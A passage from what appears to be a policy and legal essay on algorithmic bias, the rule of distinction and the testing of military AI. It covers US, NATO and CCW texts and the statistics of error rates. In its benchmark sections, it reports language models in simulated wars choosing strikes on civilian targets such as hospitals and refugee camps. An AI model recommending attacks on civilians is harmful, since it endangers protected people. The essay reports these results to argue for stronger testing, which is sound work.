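de Silva de Alwis (2026), in *Because We Take Our Values to War*, an article in the Chicago Journal of International Law, goes further. She argues that it is not enough for autonomous weapons to comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions. They should also be free of algorithmic bias. Her reason is that machine errors tend to follow patterns in the training data or the design, so they are predictable. She extends to AI the argument of *"Mistakes" in War* that repeated errors in American strikes were the product of a system that failed to learn.

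The provisions she relies on only partly support her position. One is Rule 88, but whether it applies to attacks is the point in dispute. The other is Article 85 of Additional Protocol I, which makes apartheid and similar practices of racial discrimination grave breaches only when they are committed wilfully. That excludes the unintended bias that most worries her.

If the standard were taken literally, no weapon that learns from data could meet it. SIPRI reports wide agreement that no AI system will ever be entirely free of bias. Even with a nearly perfect system, someone would have to choose a fairness metric, since the metrics generally cannot all be met at once, and a developer could satisfy some of them by making the system perform worse for the groups it handles best. The standard would therefore amount to a ban on such weapons. Some people want a ban, but there are more direct arguments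 for it.

Requiring weapons to be free of bias could also increase harm to the group the requirement is meant to protect. Suppose soldiers at a checkpoint mistake 5 per cent of civilians for attackers, whatever group they belong to, while a weapon would mistake 1 per cent of civilians in one group and 2 per cent in another. Only the soldiers would pass a test for bias, but if the army keeps them there instead of using the weapon, civilians in the second group will be two and a half times as likely to be mistaken for attackers.

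De Silva de Alwis could answer that nobody has such reliable figures for a real weapon, and that one faulty model may repeat its mistake across thousands of strikes, while the prejudices of individual soldiers vary. These are good reasons to make armies test a system for bias before they use it, but they do not show that any remaining difference should disqualify the system. Her article also makes a more modest demand, that states reduce harmful biases to the extent that they are predictable. An army can meet that demand, and much of it already follows from the duty to take precautions. Writing it down would still help, because otherwise an army that never looks for a bias can claim that it could not have predicted it.

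### When somebody intends to harm a group

A party to a conflict can discriminate by accident, but the gravest crimes against groups require intent. The statute of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia lists persecution on political, racial or religious grounds as a crime against humanity when it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Genocide requires intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. A commander who uses software that undercounts a minority has not committed either crime merely because the minority suffers more.

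The legal position changes if he keeps using the software *because* the minority suffers more, or orders engineers to lower the cut-off for one ethnic group to put more of its civilians on the target list. Kamunde notes that evidence of ethnic discrimination can help investigators decide which offences to pursue as genocide and which as crimes against humanity. A plan to destroy a group is unlawful even if it helps a military campaign, and Mona Rishmawi, a former UN human rights official who also took part in the discussion, adds that policies leading to genocide may fail the test of military necessity.

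An appeal to the ordinary rules of war does little to defend someone who intends to destroy a group. Timmermans reports that the Bosnian Serb general Ratko Mladić claimed to have respected civilian immunity at Srebrenica because he let women, children and the elderly go. In 2017 the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted him of genocide for the killing of the men and boys there.

A regime could persecute an ethnic group using software that is unbiased in the statistical sense. If it trained a classifier to identify members of that group and the classifier never made a mistake, the error rate would be zero for every group. Prosecutors would find the evidence of the crime in the orders, the messages between officials and the choice of what the classifier was built to identify.

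## What do military policies and treaty talks say about bias?

Lawyers disagree about whether the law of war forbids unequal attacks, so most official commitments on bias in military AI appear in policy documents and draft treaty texts. Nearly all of these commitments use the phrase "unintended bias", but few define it.

### "Equitable" instead of "fair"

The phrase "unintended bias" entered American policy in October 2019 through the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*. The board, an independent committee that advised the Pentagon, recommended that military AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. By "equitable" it meant that the Pentagon should take deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people, in both combat and non-combat systems.

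In a longer supporting document, the Defense Innovation Board explained why it chose the word "equitable" over "fair", the term AI researchers usually use. The Pentagon has a mantra that fights should not be fair, because a lopsided advantage deters enemies and so makes war less likely. The board also expected the principle to matter more outside combat. It reasoned that the department already intends to harm its adversaries, where law and ethics allow, and that using AI to do so does not change the rules. Its detailed examples are therefore about administration. Promotion software might learn from biased old records. In Idaho, a judge ruled in 2016 against an automated tool for allocating disability benefits, which had flawed data and gave disproportionate results for different populations.

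The point about adversaries is correct but limited, because group bias in war mostly endangers civilians, whom the department does not intend to harm. A combat system that fails to detect people in wheelchairs has a bias problem, and the maxim about unfair fights does not address it.

The board added that "not all bias is bad", an idea from Danks and London. It wanted systems "appropriately biased to target certain adversarial combatants more successfully" while sparing civilians. Bias in this sense is a weighting that a designer chooses. A system with the right weighting would be good at telling combatants from civilians, so this passage comes closer to addressing distinction than anything else the board wrote about equity. The passage does not cover what happens if the designer chooses the wrong weighting.

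The board left distinction to the existing law of war. It covered accuracy under its "reliable" principle, which calls for a well-defined domain of use and testing within that domain throughout a system's life. Software that mistakes schools for barracks would therefore fail this principle regardless of who attended the schools.

### How the wording spread

The Pentagon adopted the five principles on 21 February 2020 but weakened the wording on bias, changing "avoid" to "minimize" and dropping the words about harm to people. It reaffirmed this version in 2021. NATO included a similar principle in its AI strategy that October, and Britain's Ministry of Defence published its own in 2022. In 2023 the United States repeated the "minimize" wording in its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding commitments that dozens of states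 have endorsed.

| Text | Commitment on bias | Meaning of "bias" | Where the law of war comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Board, 2019 | Avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people | Group bias in the examples about staff and benefits, deliberate weighting in the remark about targets | An existing framework around the principles |
| US principles, 2020 | Minimise unintended bias | Undefined, so it could be group bias or any systematic error | An existing framework around the principles |
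| NATO, 2021 | Minimise unintended bias in AI applications and data sets | Undefined | A separate principle of lawfulness |
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2022 | Mitigate unexpected or unintended biases and harms | Mainly group bias | Existing law, with the principle covering further harms |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Minimise unintended bias | Undefined | A separate measure on complying with the law |

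Leaving "bias" undefined may have been practical. The declaration covers weapons and decision-support systems as well as payroll, recruitment and promotion, according to an article published by the US Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing, and no single definition would suit all of these uses. But without a definition, an official could meet the commitment by fixing a promotion tool and never look at a target detector. The British principle is the most specific, since the ministry singles out discriminatory outcomes and addresses harms beyond those that existing legal and ethical frameworks already accept.

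The word "unintended" also limits these commitments. Treating every man of military age as a fighter is a deliberate choice, and so is defining a militant broadly enough to include civil defence workers. A promise to minimise unintended bias may not cover such choices, even though they expose whole categories of civilians to attack. The designers could have intended the criterion but not the harm, and the texts leave unclear whether the bias would then count as unintended. Distinction avoids this problem because it forbids attacking a civilian on the basis of sex or age alone, whatever the designer intended.

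### "Gone are the days of equitable AI"

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy signed by Hegseth. It forbids the department to use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers to prompts, and it makes "model objectivity" a main criterion for buying AI. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth said in a speech that month, "Gone are the days of equitable AI." He said responsible AI would now mean "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department.

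In these documents, bias means political slant. A month earlier, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) had directed all federal agencies to buy language models that put truth and objectivity first. The White House has since used "bias" in the same sense for national security. This meaning doesn't cover group bias or a sensor's systematic error well.

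Hegseth's objection to tuning has some basis. Forcing a classifier to mark every community at the same rate will usually make it worse at finding fighters. A standard of truthfulness could also expose some group bias, since software that labels a district's civilian men as fighters is giving false answers. But the strategy refers to "responses to user prompts", and many targeting programs label images or phone records without anyone typing a question.

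Mark Dalton, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, asked what objectivity would mean when a system recommends targeting priorities. The Defense Innovation Board had argued in a 2019 footnote that every system has some bias because of the metrics and data its designers choose, so it was misleading to keep emphasising complete objectivity.

The status of the five 2020 principles is now uncertain. The strategy neither names nor rescinds them, but it orders the Pentagon's chief AI office to bring existing guidance into line. After Hegseth's speech, officials seem unlikely to rely on the "equitable" principle, though the other four conflict less with the new policy. The principles still matter for weapons because the 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires weapons containing AI to be consistent with them. In June 2026 President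 Trump ordered the department to update that directive within 90 days. The update was still pending in late July, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026).

### Did the checks on accuracy go too?

On paper, most of them remain. Trump's order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which mentions bias only to forbid agencies to "embed ideological bias" in AI. It also requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions, which would cover a sensor that fails on unfamiliar soil. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to submit standard testing methods. The Pentagon had also been looking for a system to test new models against mission-specific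 benchmarks, according to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026).

Other measures make those checks easier to skip. The January strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to fielding AI and sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not in a statute. Under it, the newest commercial models should be in use within 30 days of public release. The strategy also states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". The Pentagon's budget request would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). A week after the June memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of rewriting the weapons directive quickly, including less time for testing.

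Most of this comes from the push for speed, which would probably have put pressure on testing even without any mention of ideology. The link to ideology is closer in the June memorandum, which rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) justified this partly by saying that the older document had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The framework that accompanied Biden's memorandum did contain rules against discrimination, but it also barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw it. That rule was unrelated to ideology and would have protected civilians in any community.

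The effect of the new emphasis on truthfulness also depends on what testers treat as true. The strategy lists two decades of data from military and intelligence operations as one of America's main advantages in AI. If those data include the drone campaigns' disputed records classifying dead men as combatants, a benchmark built on them would reward a model for repeating any mistakes in them.

Congress may write some of the checks into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the weapons directive's existing review process a legal requirement. Liang reports that the bill would also require realistic testing against adversaries who adapt, and a repository of failures and near misses. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and the Senate's text may not become law.

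### Bias in the Geneva talks

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts has met there since 2017. The group decides by consensus, so a few states can block a text.

According to UNIDIR (2024), delegates to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts began to discuss bias in data sets and algorithms in 2019, as a matter of both ethics and weapon performance. From 2021 they treated gender bias as part of risk mitigation, but the group's final documents of 2022 and 2023 left it out. In March 2024 several states submitted a working paper, *Addressing Bias in Autonomous Weapons*. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico and Panama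 as its sponsors, and SIPRI (2024) adds Austria, Belgium and Uruguay.

Bode (2024) reports in *Falling under the radar* that the group then had its most substantive discussion of bias so far, under the agenda item on risk mitigation and confidence building. Bode, who studies war at the University of Southern Denmark, argues that technical solutions are not enough because bias is as much a social problem as a technical one. The officers' account of Lavender supports this, since better data would not have corrected a decision to lower the cut-off or to broaden the definition of an operative.

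Also in 2024, the UN Secretary-General asked states for their views on autonomous weapons. About a third of the submissions mentioned bias, a substantial share given that the subject is missing from the expert group's recent final documents. But a state that calls bias a risk has not necessarily taken a position on whether a biased attack is unlawful.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the 18 December 2025 version of the expert group's draft, treats bias and distinction differently. It prohibits making civilians the object of an attack by an autonomous weapon, and allows the use of such weapons only in accordance with distinction, proportionality and precautions. Bias appears in a later part, which lists what states "should" do "in addition to their legal obligations". They should do what they can to guard against "unintended bias, including bias in data sets". A separate item covers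 automation bias.

Obeying the rule of distinction is therefore a condition of using the weapon, while dealing with bias is a matter of good practice. The drafters may still have regarded bias as legally relevant, because the same list includes legal reviews of new weapons, which Additional Protocol I already requires of its parties. The text does not define bias. The earlier version that Colijn and Podar criticised in 2024 mentioned only bias in data sets and automation bias, but the word "including" now leaves room for bias from other sources, such as a badly chosen proxy. The British disarmament group Article 36 had objected in its briefing *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* (2025) that an earlier draft neglected discrimination resulting from a system's design.

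### The 2026 sessions

The experts met twice in 2026, in March and from 31 August to 4 September, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*. At the second session, they considered a draft report for the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November, where states could decide to negotiate a treaty, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript.

Bias was not the main obstacle in the treaty talks. More than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). Russia and the United States were among those that opposed new binding rules, arguing that existing law was enough, Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March. Some delegations still objected to wording on human control, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

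Before the last session, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) listed the parts of the draft that states had to keep. The list included the definition of an autonomous weapon, the prohibitions, the measures on human control, and the requirements for testing and reliability, but it did not mention bias.

The ICRC also wanted to add two rules, one banning autonomous weapons that target people and the other restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. Its reasons concern distinction. A bus that has carried troops may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes it, whereas a tank is very unlikely to become a civilian object. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) had also called for a ban on systems that target people,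 but its reasons included algorithmic bias and the loss of human dignity.

The ICRC's two rules would prevent much group bias, although neither uses the word "bias". A weapon that attacks only tanks does not have to decide which men in a village are fighters, so it cannot make that decision less accurately for one community than for another. It could still fail to detect children near the tank. The rules would not cover decision-support systems such as Maven and Lavender, because the draft applies only to autonomous weapons.

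### Should the legal duty and the ethical aim stay separate?

In 2026 a commentary on the British Ministry of Defence's approach argued that legal and ethical duties should be stated separately. One reason to agree is that organisations often weigh ethical principles against each other. The Defense Innovation Board accepted that some of its five principles might override others, depending on the context. That may be reasonable for equity and traceability, but no commander is allowed to set aside the rule against attacking civilians. If a list included both distinction and a promise to "minimize" bias, readers could mistake the prohibition for another goal.

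Hegseth's speech gives some support to this view. He rejected "equitable AI" but kept the requirement to obey the law. He could do this without appearing to reject distinction, because the legal duty to distinguish did not depend on the Pentagon's ethical principles.

Others want bias in the rules because they think naming it makes compliance with the law more likely, and some would make it a separate legal standard. An officer told only to verify targets may never ask whether the software recognises the local way of surrendering, and a written instruction to check would prompt the question. But a separate ethical heading is easier to drop, as the Pentagon's experience shows. If the 2020 principles had instead required reliable performance for every population in the area of use, that requirement would have been hard to dismiss as ideology.

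The second argument is that the instruction on bias belongs in the Geneva draft's existing prohibition on using a weapon whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. A commander who ignores a weapon's known tendency to misidentify or overlook a group of people has not properly anticipated what it will do. States could leave the rule of distinction unchanged and define the biases that matter for attacks as those that lead a weapon to mistake civilians for targets or fail to detect civilians nearby.

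## How should distinction and group bias be tested?

Promises to minimise bias or protect civilians are hard to check unless somebody tests the software and records its mistakes. States can already do this through legal reviews of new weapons and operational testing.

### Weapons reviews and operational tests

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, notes that this is one of the few rules of IHL that apply in peacetime and in war. According to the ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons*, states must complete the review before they give the weapon to their forces, and the vast majority of states are party to the Protocol. The United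 States is not, but it reviews weapons under its own rules.

A lawyer can usually review a rifle once because it will work the same way next year, but software changes with updates and performs differently in different places. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) draws on the example of cyber weapons, which also change after approval, to consider when a state should review a learning system again. It also considers which AI tools need a review. A program that only recommends targets may not count as a weapon, means or method of warfare. If a state's lawyers take that view, software like Lavender could help choose thousands of targets without any legal review.

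Even a change that looks purely technical can affect a model's compliance with IHL. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945 and scored how often their recommendations complied with IHL. It also tested compressed versions of three small models, made to run faster on a laptop. Compression cut the compliance score of one of them, Llama-3.2-3B, from 31 to 7.5 per cent. A review of only the full-size version would not have revealed how poorly the compressed one performed.

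The Strategist commentary *Keeping up with conflict* recommends that weapons reviews start early, involve technical experts as well as lawyers, and examine empirical evidence and the weapon's intended use. Much of that evidence has to come from operational testing, in which troops use the system in conditions that resemble combat. In the United States, the armed services run these tests, and an independent Pentagon office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), judges whether they are adequate. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the office's work as timely, rigorous and independent, but DOT&E has also acknowledged gaps in the ability to test long-range, networked "kill chains", the sequences of sensors, software and weapons that lead from detection to strike.

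In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end its contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110 active programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the staff cuts limit the depth and breadth of oversight, and that the loss of one support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. The services still test their weapons, but fewer people outside them can check whether the tests were realistic.

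### Equal results across regions

Testers who treat distinction and group bias as one problem can misread their results. The most dangerous mistake is to take equal results across groups as a sign that attacks will be lawful. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, measured legal risk and regional bias in the same experiment, which lets readers see how much the two can differ.

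Each run simulated an air war among six anonymous countries, all controlled by the same language model. In each of 14 turns, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen of these were strikes, with five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran each of three models 30 times, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. Everything except the region stayed the same.

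| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | 67% | About 33% | 17% |
| Average strikes on civilian targets per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Average strikes on dual-use targets per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

The region had no detectable effect on strikes against civilian targets. An auditor who looked only for regional bias in those strikes would have passed all three models, even though each chose to attack civilians in some runs.

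The study found regional differences in the dual-use strikes but not in choices that were plainly wrong. Gemini-2.5 chose 82 per cent more dual-use strikes in the Middle East than in the South China Sea, and LLaMA-3.1 chose 48 per cent more in Eastern Europe. But a bridge or a power station can be a military objective, depending on the circumstances, so these differences do not show that any strike was unlawful.

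In each run, six countries could take three actions in each of 14 turns, for a total of 252. Choosing at random from the list would produce about 42 strikes on civilian targets, so even LLaMA-3.1 mostly avoided them. Drinkall did not compare the models with human players, and accepts that a list with so many strikes may have encouraged aggression. The list named every target, so the experiment measured which targets a model would choose, not whether it could recognise a hospital in an image.

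The finding that region made no difference is also weak, because Drinkall had only 30 runs per region. Civilian strikes occurred in about four runs in ten, and at that rate a researcher would need roughly 90 runs per region to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points between two regions. Drinkall calls for more runs before anyone draws firm conclusions about regional bias.

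He also gave each civilian or dual-use strike an expected death toll based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a short test would have missed most of the increase.

In *WARBENCH*, Li and colleagues tested newer models in January and February 2026. Compliance scores ranged from 92 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B. The striking regional difference was in refusals. All three closed commercial models refused scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused one from the former Soviet Union. Refusing more often did not go with better compliance. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18 per cent of the scenarios and scored 88.5 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8 per cent and scored higher. Making refusals equal across regions would therefore do little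 to make the recommendations lawful.

### Averages, weather and separate cut-offs

Merging the problems can also lead testers to make the opposite mistake of treating high overall accuracy as evidence that all civilians are equally protected. Suppose a detector finds 95 per cent of adults but only 75 per cent of children, a gap about as large as the one *Bias Behind the Wheel* measured in pedestrian detectors. If one person in ten in the test images is a child, the detector finds 93 per cent of people overall. Improving adult detection to 98 per cent would raise the overall figure to almost 96 per cent, but the detector would still find only 75 per cent of children.

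The usual remedy, collecting images with better coverage of age, sex and ethnicity, is right if some groups were missing from the data. But a collection that includes every group in the right proportion can still consist entirely of summer daylight pictures from one kind of camera. In Pentagon figures published in 2024, Maven was less than half as accurate in bad weather as it was overall. That drop is larger than the 20-point gap between children and adults, although the tasks were different.

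Little other public data breaks down military image recognition by season or terrain, and the closest recent figures are for language models. In *WARBENCH*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 for the quality of its tactical decisions in open country and 0.80 in cities, while DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 0.85 to 0.64. These scores measure planning rather than object recognition, but they are lower in cities, where most civilians live.

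Better images of Iranian children would not have corrected the database entry that led to the strike on the school in Minab. A test of a targeting system should include its records, with extra samples of the oldest ones. SIPRI uses "data drift" to describe how conditions move away from the training data as a war goes on. Its experts favoured smaller data sets specific to the place of use, partly because users can spot problems in them more easily. But an army must then gather more data about the local population, and some of the experts warned that this means more surveillance.

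Engineers can also close a gap by giving each group its own cut-off. Suppose a rifle detector wrongly marks 2 per cent of civilians in a town and 4 per cent in a farming district, where people carry hoes and long-handled spades. Most people in the district belong to an ethnic minority, so an audit by ethnicity finds a gap. Lowering the cut-off for the majority would close the gap by wrongly marking more majority civilians, without reducing errors for the minority.

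Raising the cut-off for the minority would reduce harm, but it would not protect majority farmers, who are as likely as their minority neighbours to have a hoe mistaken for a rifle. The army would also need software to identify people's ethnicity, which would make errors of its own and have obvious potential for abuse. A stricter cut-off for everyone in the farming district is a better temporary measure, because the error comes from mistaking farm tools for rifles. The lasting fix is to train the detector on farm tools.

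### Counting errors in the right place

A test for distinction should count how many protected people and objects the system marks as lawful targets in the place where the army intends to use it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how to match tests to the conditions of use for AI systems in general. Testers first estimate how often each condition will occur, such as fog, darkness or a crowded street. They then draw test cases at random in those proportions and calculate how many they need. According to the paper, existing test cases often do not match the conditions of use and new ones take a long time to label, so it recommends adding simulations.

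A good record in other wars is a poor substitute for testing. According to the ICRC (2026), forces have generally used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians. Even 20 years of intercepting missiles would not show how a system would behave in a market.

Random sampling gives a representative error rate, but it may include very few difficult cases. Testers therefore also need a collection of difficult cases, such as ambulances, armed hunters, journalists who interview militants, and buildings whose use has changed. They should report the two sets of results separately, because the failure rate on difficult cases does not show how often the system will fail in use.

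Precision depends on the base rate, so a test with too high a share of fighters makes the software look better than it is. Consider a system that finds 90 per cent of fighters and wrongly marks 1 per cent of civilians. If half the people tested were fighters, 99 per cent of its marks would be right, but if only one person in 1,000 were a fighter, about 8 per cent would be. Testers can use the same two error rates to calculate precision for several plausible base rates, and an officer should see the figure for the place where she is working.

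To reach 90 per cent precision where one person in 1,000 is a fighter, the software could wrongly mark no more than about one civilian in 10,000. Showing an error rate that low requires a very large test.

### What a test without errors proves

Suppose software wrongly marks a share p of civilians. The chance that it makes no mistakes in a test of n civilians is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided that the trials are independent. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one for which this chance is 5 per cent:

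(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no cases does not prove a drug is safe, and that readers should also ask how carefully the researchers looked.

The table applies the rule to targeting software. The last column assumes that the software finds 90 per cent of fighters and that one person in 100 is a fighter.

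| Civilians tested, with none wrongly marked | Upper bound on the false positive rate (95% confidence) | Wrong marks this allows per 10,000 civilians | Precision at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 48% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 90% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 99% |

Even if a system makes no mistakes on 300 civilians, most of its marks could still be wrong. One mistake in the 300 would raise the upper bound on the error rate to about 1.6 per cent. Testers may also want more than 95 per cent confidence when lives are at stake, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other confidence levels. At 99 per cent the bound is about 4.6/n, so a perfect score on 300 civilians would not rule out an error rate of 1.5 per cent.

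The trials must also be independent. Three hundred frames from one drone flight show the same people in the same light, so they may provide little more evidence than a single trial. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, similarly warns that shared equipment, shared operators or continuous running can make trials correlated. An army with 300 images from ten flights should be much less confident than the table suggests.

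Larger tests cannot protect against an enemy who reacts to the system. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes the general point that a stricter test does not limit changes that begin after testing ends. If fighters learn that a detector looks for pickup trucks and start using ambulances, the measured error rate no longer applies. Analysts therefore have to keep testing during the war by checking a random sample of what the system marked and what it left alone.

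### Doubt, surrender and the person at the screen

Because of the presumption of civilian status, testers need to know what the system does with things it cannot identify. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from the German sensor company HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a classifier trained on the 20 most common ship types in a naval database. It was tested on a whaling ship, a type that was apparently not in its training data. The highest score was 28 per cent for "training ship", which the paper treats as a civilian class, followed by 20 per cent for "patrol boat".

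Because the scores are so similar, the system in their scenario warns the officer and highlights the parts of the image that produced each score. The officer sees that the high military score came from a harpoon, recognises a fishing vessel, and orders the submarine to dive out of its way. Software should handle doubt this way, but the scenario uses only one image, which the developers chose for the purpose. Other classifiers give high scores to unfamiliar objects. A proper test would include hundreds of objects from outside the training data and count how many the system confidently labels as military.

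Surrender needs its own trials because recordings of real surrenders are rare. Testers could ask people from the region to act out local ways of giving up, at different distances and partly hidden by walls or smoke, and add actors who lie still as if badly wounded. Even if the system handled all 30 staged surrenders correctly, its true failure rate could still be one in ten.

For decision-support software, the result that matters is the target list that remains after people have checked it. Testers can insert known mistakes into a normal day's output and count how many the analysts approve. The analysts should work at the speed the army expects in war. They should first see long runs of correct output, since people tend to over-trust software that is nearly always right.

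What the army tells its analysts about the software also affects how much they trust it. In the aircraft experiment at West Point, Kahn and colleagues described some advisers as having had "extensive testing and training" and others as still in training. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials after advice from the "extensively tested" advisers and in 4.6 per cent after advice from those in training. It made little difference whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person. The researchers had chosen at random whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" advisers were no more reliable in the experiment and the cadets trusted them more because of the description alone. The researchers nevertheless see the result as a sign of well-calibrated trust. If an army tells its officers that software has passed extensive tests without saying where it was tested, the tests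 themselves could make a strike on civilians more likely.

Testers should record what the screen showed as well as what people decided. Experts still disagree about whether the crew of the USS Vincennes relied too much on the ship's system. Crootof treats the case as automation bias, while Kahn and colleagues write that the system had identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. The two accounts imply opposite changes in training.

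### Comparing groups

A test for group bias uses the same records but compares the false positive rate and the share of missed civilians between groups. People who know the area should choose the groups. Ethnicity, sex, age and disability are obvious candidates, but the journalist in the SKYNET slides and the civil defence workers Lavender marked were at risk because of their jobs.

Comparing systems or groups takes far more data than most testers expect. *Physical AI* calculates that telling a 60 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one takes about 356 trials for each system, under the usual standards for statistical tests. By the same method, telling a false positive rate of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent takes about 2,300 civilians from each group. A smaller test that finds no significant gap is very weak evidence that the groups face equal risk.

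*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* points out that dividing the data further makes the results less reliable. Suppose 600 civilians are split by two sexes, three age bands and five ethnic communities. Each of the 30 groups will have about 20 people, and even a group with no observed errors could have a true error rate as high as 14 per cent. With 30 comparisons, one or two will probably also look significant by chance.

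Matching trials in pairs can reduce the number of trials needed. Testers could film the same street twice, once with a person walking and once with the same person in a wheelchair. Suppose that in 200 pairs, the detector finds the person in both films 176 times and in neither film 4 times. In 18 pairs it finds the person only when walking, and in 2 pairs only when in the wheelchair. If the wheelchair made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 2 would occur by chance about once in 2,500 tests. This is a form of McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs with different results.

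When testers find a gap, they should examine the images and records behind it. If the software misses wheelchair users because the training data contained hardly any, testers can add more examples and repeat the test. If it marks many migrants, they may find that it relies on prepaid phones, in which case they should remove that feature or require other evidence. Comparing people in similar conditions helps identify the cause. For example, if the gap for a mountain community disappears when testers compare it with other mountain villages, terrain is the more likely cause, but the community still faces the higher risk until somebody fixes the problem.

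Models that describe images in words need particular care, because analysts may use them to summarise video. *VIGNETTE* (2025) found three such models less accurate about people from marginalised groups, including Sikhs in turbans and people with some disabilities. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) tested five models on questions about personal traits. All five were more likely than average to answer "yes" about Middle Eastern people for at least 88 per cent of the negative traits, and about men for more than 60 per cent. None of these models was built for targeting, so the results are a reason to test military systems, but not evidence of how those systems behave. The answers about traits also show a fault that an accuracy score would miss, because nobody can correctly label a stranger's character from a photograph.

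### Who decides which answers are correct?

Measuring any of these error rates requires knowing who was really a civilian. Suppose an army builds a test set from 1,000 men it killed and recorded as fighters, 200 of whom were civilians. Software that marked all 1,000 as fighters would get a perfect score. Better software that marked only the 800 real fighters would appear to have missed 200, and developers who trusted the test would reject it.

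The same happens when analysts supply the answers, because they bring their own definition of a fighter, as Lavender's checkers did. Even the whaling ship example has a doubtful label, because the "civilian" answer was a training ship in a database of fighting ships, and most training ships belong to navies. A classifier with no fishing boats among its classes could not have given the right answer.

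Tests of legal knowledge depend on a definition too. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on 519 multiple-choice questions written from American documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81 to 95 per cent. The test marks answers according to US doctrine, so a question about the cook in the rebel camp could have a different answer under the ICRC's guidance.

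A high score on such a test also does not mean that a model will apply the rules it can recite. GPT-4o scored 95.4 per cent, among the best results Johns and colleagues reported, yet it chose a civilian target in about a third of Drinkall's simulation runs. The comparison is loose, because the test uses short questions with three possible answers, while each simulation lasts 14 turns. Still, an army could learn little from the test score about what the model would recommend in a crisis.

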